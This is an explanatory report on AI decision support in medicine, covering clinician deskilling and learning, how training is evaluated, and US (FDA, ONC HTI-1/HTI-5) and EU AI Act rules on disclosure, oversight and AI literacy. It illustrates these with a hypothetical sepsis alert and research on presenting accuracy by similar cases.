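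The drop is large enough to matter, since a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But the study was an observational comparison of two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could have contributed. It involved 19 experienced doctors, so it is weak evidence about trainees, who may never acquire the skill these doctors already had. The study also didn't test whether regular sessions without AI could have kept detection up.

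Penda's clinicians seem to have moved in the other direction. At the start of the study, the tool's first check of at least one part of the notes came up red in 45% of visits among clinicians with AI. This fell to 35% by the end, while the share among clinicians without AI stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning, because the first check of each part comes before the clinician has seen any advice on it. Advice on the history could have improved later decisions in the same visit, but the fall also appeared in the checks on history alone. The clinicians may have learned medicine, or only how to write notes that the tool would not mark red. Switching the tool off for a few weeks would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

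The timing of the help may explain the difference between the two cases. The colonoscopy software points to a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can search less, whereas AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written. If so, the order of steps in the teaching exercise would also help preserve skill, but no study has directly compared the two arrangements.

Natalie Pageler, a paediatrician and informatics specialist at Stanford, argues for unaided practice by comparing it to the way children learn their multiplication tables before they use a calculator. She says doctors in training no longer write every admission order from scratch, but they still learn what an order consists of so that they can correct a ready-made one.

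### What evaluations of training measure

People who evaluate training often separate four levels of result: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether patients do better. Much of the research on students and AI goes no further than the second level. The review *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* lists surveys of how often students use AI, what they think of it and whether they feel it helps. In one, 96% of the medical students said the diagnostic tool Glass AI had increased their confidence. The review warns that these results are not direct evidence that students have become dependent on AI or that their clinical reasoning has suffered.

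Studies often rely on self-reports even to measure knowledge. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study that used self-report surveys to track how AI-assisted diagnosis, AI literacy and critical thinking were related over time. Someone who overestimates their ability to spot a bad recommendation would score well on such a survey.

Penda measured effects at more levels than most programmes do, and the results became less favourable as the measures got closer to the patient. Only 63% of the clinicians with AI answered a survey, but all who did said it improved their care. Their behaviour also changed, and independent physicians found fewer errors in their notes. But neither study found a clear improvement in patients' health.

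Patient satisfaction can't replace those harder measures. In a later analysis of the first Penda study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinician trained to refuse unnecessary antibiotics could therefore score worse on a patient survey for correctly refusing one.

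## Legal duties to disclose how a tool works and to train its users

Stanford, Penda and the hospitals described above chose to train their students and staff, but some laws require parts of both remedies. The main American rules cover disclosure and do not require hospitals to train anyone. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both disclosure and training. Neither legal system requires developers to build interpretable models.

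### The American test for decision-support software

American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software has to meet four criteria:

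1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

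The fourth criterion makes transparency a condition of the exemption, not a duty for every tool. Software that does not meet this criterion is still legal but remains a device under FDA oversight. The EEG network, the chest X-ray models and the melanoma system described earlier would all fail the first criterion, however well their outputs were explained, because they analyse images or signals.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, and it is not binding. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide:

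- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality of data the software needs
- a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The FDA recommends that developers provide adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the description of the method can be a summary, and the FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches. These recommendations don't rule out a black-box model if its developer describes its inputs, data and test results well.

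FDA's examples show what it considers adequate disclosure. One program that passes compares a kidney patient's record with treatment guidelines, shows which criteria the patient meets, and flags any missing information. Another, which suggests what to do after a mammogram, fails. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and reports its overall performance, but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

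A good explanation does not exempt software from regulation as a device when the decision is urgent. FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis of a time-sensitive recommendation, and it notes that urgency increases automation bias. It therefore classes software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device. For the same reason, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a calculator that predicts future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate an otherwise identical one that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

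The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons for a recommendation will use their own judgement, but the experiments give only limited support for this. In the JAMA trial, most of the harm from biased models remained when heat maps exposed the bias. In the GPT-4 experiment, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the accompanying reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. The kidney program is a better candidate for the exemption, because a doctor can compare its advice with a published guideline. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth criterion, but it does not specifically ask for evidence that users reject wrong recommendations.

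### The source-attribute rule and its withdrawal

A separate American rule applied to hospitals' health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for such software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

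A rule known as HTI-1 required developers to disclose "source attributes", a set of facts about each decision-support tool, by the end of 2024. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered predictive tools, including AI, that developers supplied as part of certified software. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives sepsis prediction as an example of a predictive tool. A hospital that bought a separate tool from another company could not count on the same disclosure.

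According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes developers had to disclose included the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it used certain demographic, social and health-status data. For predictive tools, developers also had to disclose measures of validity and fairness, plans for monitoring, and the results of external validation. Developers without external results had to indicate that none were available.

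Users had to have access to a plain-language description, either on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it went ahead with its plan to end the source attribute requirement. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the deleted duties, which include giving users access to the attributes and managing the risks of predictive tools. The old requirement formally remains in force until the change takes effect on 28 December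 2026.

ONC's reasons concern use as well as cost. National Law Review reports that developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. The American Hospital Association nevertheless asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

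The evidence on use doesn't settle whether the attributes were worthless, because it comes from reports about clinical users. A doctor with a patient has little reason to open a page about training data, but a committee choosing a sepsis model has good reason to. If one person in a hospital read the page and rejected a poorly validated tool as a result, patients throughout the hospital could benefit, even though measured use would be close to zero. To show that benefit, supporters of the rule would need evidence that committees made better choices with the attributes than without them.

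Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the capabilities certification used to guarantee will depend on contracts and market expectations, and advises providers to review their agreements. Large hospital systems may have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but small clinics may not. According to National Law Review, developers may still have duties under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

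In an interview with UW News about a University of Washington review of transparency in medical AI, Soham Gadgil, one of the researchers, argues that many developers lack an incentive to be transparent because a model that scores well on standard tests will probably find users anyway. His colleague Su-In Lee describes their laboratory's audit of five dermatology AI systems available to anyone through an app store. The systems' results were frequently inaccurate, and the researchers used an explanation method to find out why. Here again, an explanation helped people who had time to study a model. The audit also shows that outsiders can sometimes test a product without the company's documents, though five skin apps are weak evidence about hospital software.

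### The European AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, who use them in their work. For a sepsis alert, the provider would usually be the software company and the deployer the hospital. Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess for safety. A sepsis alert would normally be one of these devices.

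Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could create risks to health. The instructions must describe the required input data and performance for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider can therefore comply without giving a reason for each score.

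Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system

FDA treats automation bias as a reason to keep urgent decision-support software under regulation, while the EU's Article 14 also calls for users to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the trained physicians in the Lahore trial still did worse when the AI advice contained planted errors.

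As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training, the setting and the people affected. It covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and took effect in February 2025. It prescribes no syllabus, number of hours or test, so a hospital could try to comply with a short online module or with practice at spotting wrong advice from an AI tool. For high-risk systems, Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

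An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
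| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 will therefore not apply to most medical AI devices until August 2028. European medical device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions and evidence of safety.

The Omnibus also reopened the question of who is responsible for AI literacy. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the duty in Article 4 with a duty on member states and the Commission to encourage literacy. A hospital's duty to its staff now depends on the amended wording, so the 2024 text alone is not a reliable guide.

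### One sepsis alert under both systems

In this hypothetical case, a health-record software company supplies a sepsis model based on hundreds of small decision trees. The model raises an alert at 3 a.m. for a 68-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days earlier. The table compares what the company would have to disclose.

| Information | American source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | European Article 13, from 2 August 2028 |
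|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy in testing | Yes, with external results if available | Yes |
| Known risks and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Complete list of inputs | No, only whether it uses certain kinds | When appropriate |
| The trees themselves | No | No |
| Reasons for this patient's score | No | Only what the system can provide |

In the United States, the nurse would see the alert and could follow a link to the source attributes. The nurse might read there that the model is for adults in hospital, that its AUC was 0.80 in the developer's tests, and that no external results are available. In Europe, Article 13 would require the provider to give similar information to the hospital as the deployer, but the nurse would see it only if the provider put it on the screen or the hospital passed it on.

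The nurse would not necessarily learn why the woman's score was high in either case. If the model counted an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, a routine dose given around the operation might have raised her score. The American list did not require the developer to name antibiotics as an input. Article 13 might require the company to describe that input, but the description would not tell the nurse whether antibiotics had affected this score.

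A true accuracy figure can also mislead. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently and obtained very different AUCs for the same model. A disclosure that gave Epic's figure without its definition would have hidden the most important difference. The notice that external results were unavailable would have been more useful because it would have given a buyer a reason to test the model locally.

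After 28 December 2026, the American certification programme will no longer require this disclosure. The alert will still fall within FDA's definition of a device, but the guidance on decision support does not specify what a device's developer must show users. The information the nurse gets will then depend on other device requirements, the hospital's contract and what the company chooses to provide.

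### Overall accuracy and similar cases

Most of these rules require disclosure of facts about the system as a whole. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) reports a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but describing its performance on past cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

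The article's abstract describes these people only as "participants", not as clinicians, so the result is weak evidence about doctors. It does address whether a general accuracy figure helps by itself, a question that the traffic-light trial in Lahore left open.

The finding makes sense, because an overall figure can't help a clinician separate good advice from bad, while a record of similar cases might. Suppose a hospital has checked the last 100 alerts from the imagined sepsis model:

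| Patients | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three days of surgery | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| All others | 60 | 11 | 18% |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 13% |

Surgery can raise the heart rate and the white cell count, which could explain the many false alarms in the first group. A nurse who knows only the total has the same reason to believe every alert, but one who sees the first row knows that this patient's alert is less likely than most to be correct and that the operation may have triggered it. The patient still needs an examination, since a correct alert could save her life.

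With only two of 40 alerts correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the difference between the groups might be much smaller than it looks. The figures also depend on which cases the hospital counts as similar. If it grouped patients by age instead of surgery, the same woman's alert might appear much more reliable. The hospital would also need to update the figures whenever the model or the patients changed.

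Neither European law nor the FDA requires a developer to show the record of similar cases beside each recommendation. The closest European requirement is to disclose, when appropriate, a tool's performance in particular groups. The FDA recommends disclosing untested subgroups or highly variable performance.

Wang and colleagues also found that participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. They suggest that people learn how far to rely on an AI more through exposure than through explanation. A regulator who judged disclosure by asking users whether they understood the tool could therefore reject a display that improved their decisions.

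### What clinicians ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance measures, which resemble much of what source attributes and Article 13 cover. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. Their needs also varied with role and clinical setting, so one standard page is unlikely to suit everyone.

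Chanwoo Kim, another of the University of Washington researchers, instead thinks clinicians should know basic explanation techniques so that they can explain a model's rationale to patients. The two positions are compatible if a hospital gives clinicians instructions for acting on an alert and keeps the technical details available for reviewers and for patients who ask.

Sixteen people in one country can't show what most clinicians want, and the original interviews' focus on information needs may have shaped the answers. The sepsis dosing studies also showed that preferences are a poor guide to performance. Clear instructions to treat every patient flagged by an alert could even increase over-reliance.

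With useful guidance, a nurse who received the imagined alert would know to examine the woman, check whether the operation explains her results, and call a named doctor if any doubt remains. The nurse would also know how to report a false alarm. The Dutch clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but they reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors. Article 14 would enable the nurse to disregard the alert, but a nurse who expects to be blamed for missing a case of sepsis may not feel free to do so.
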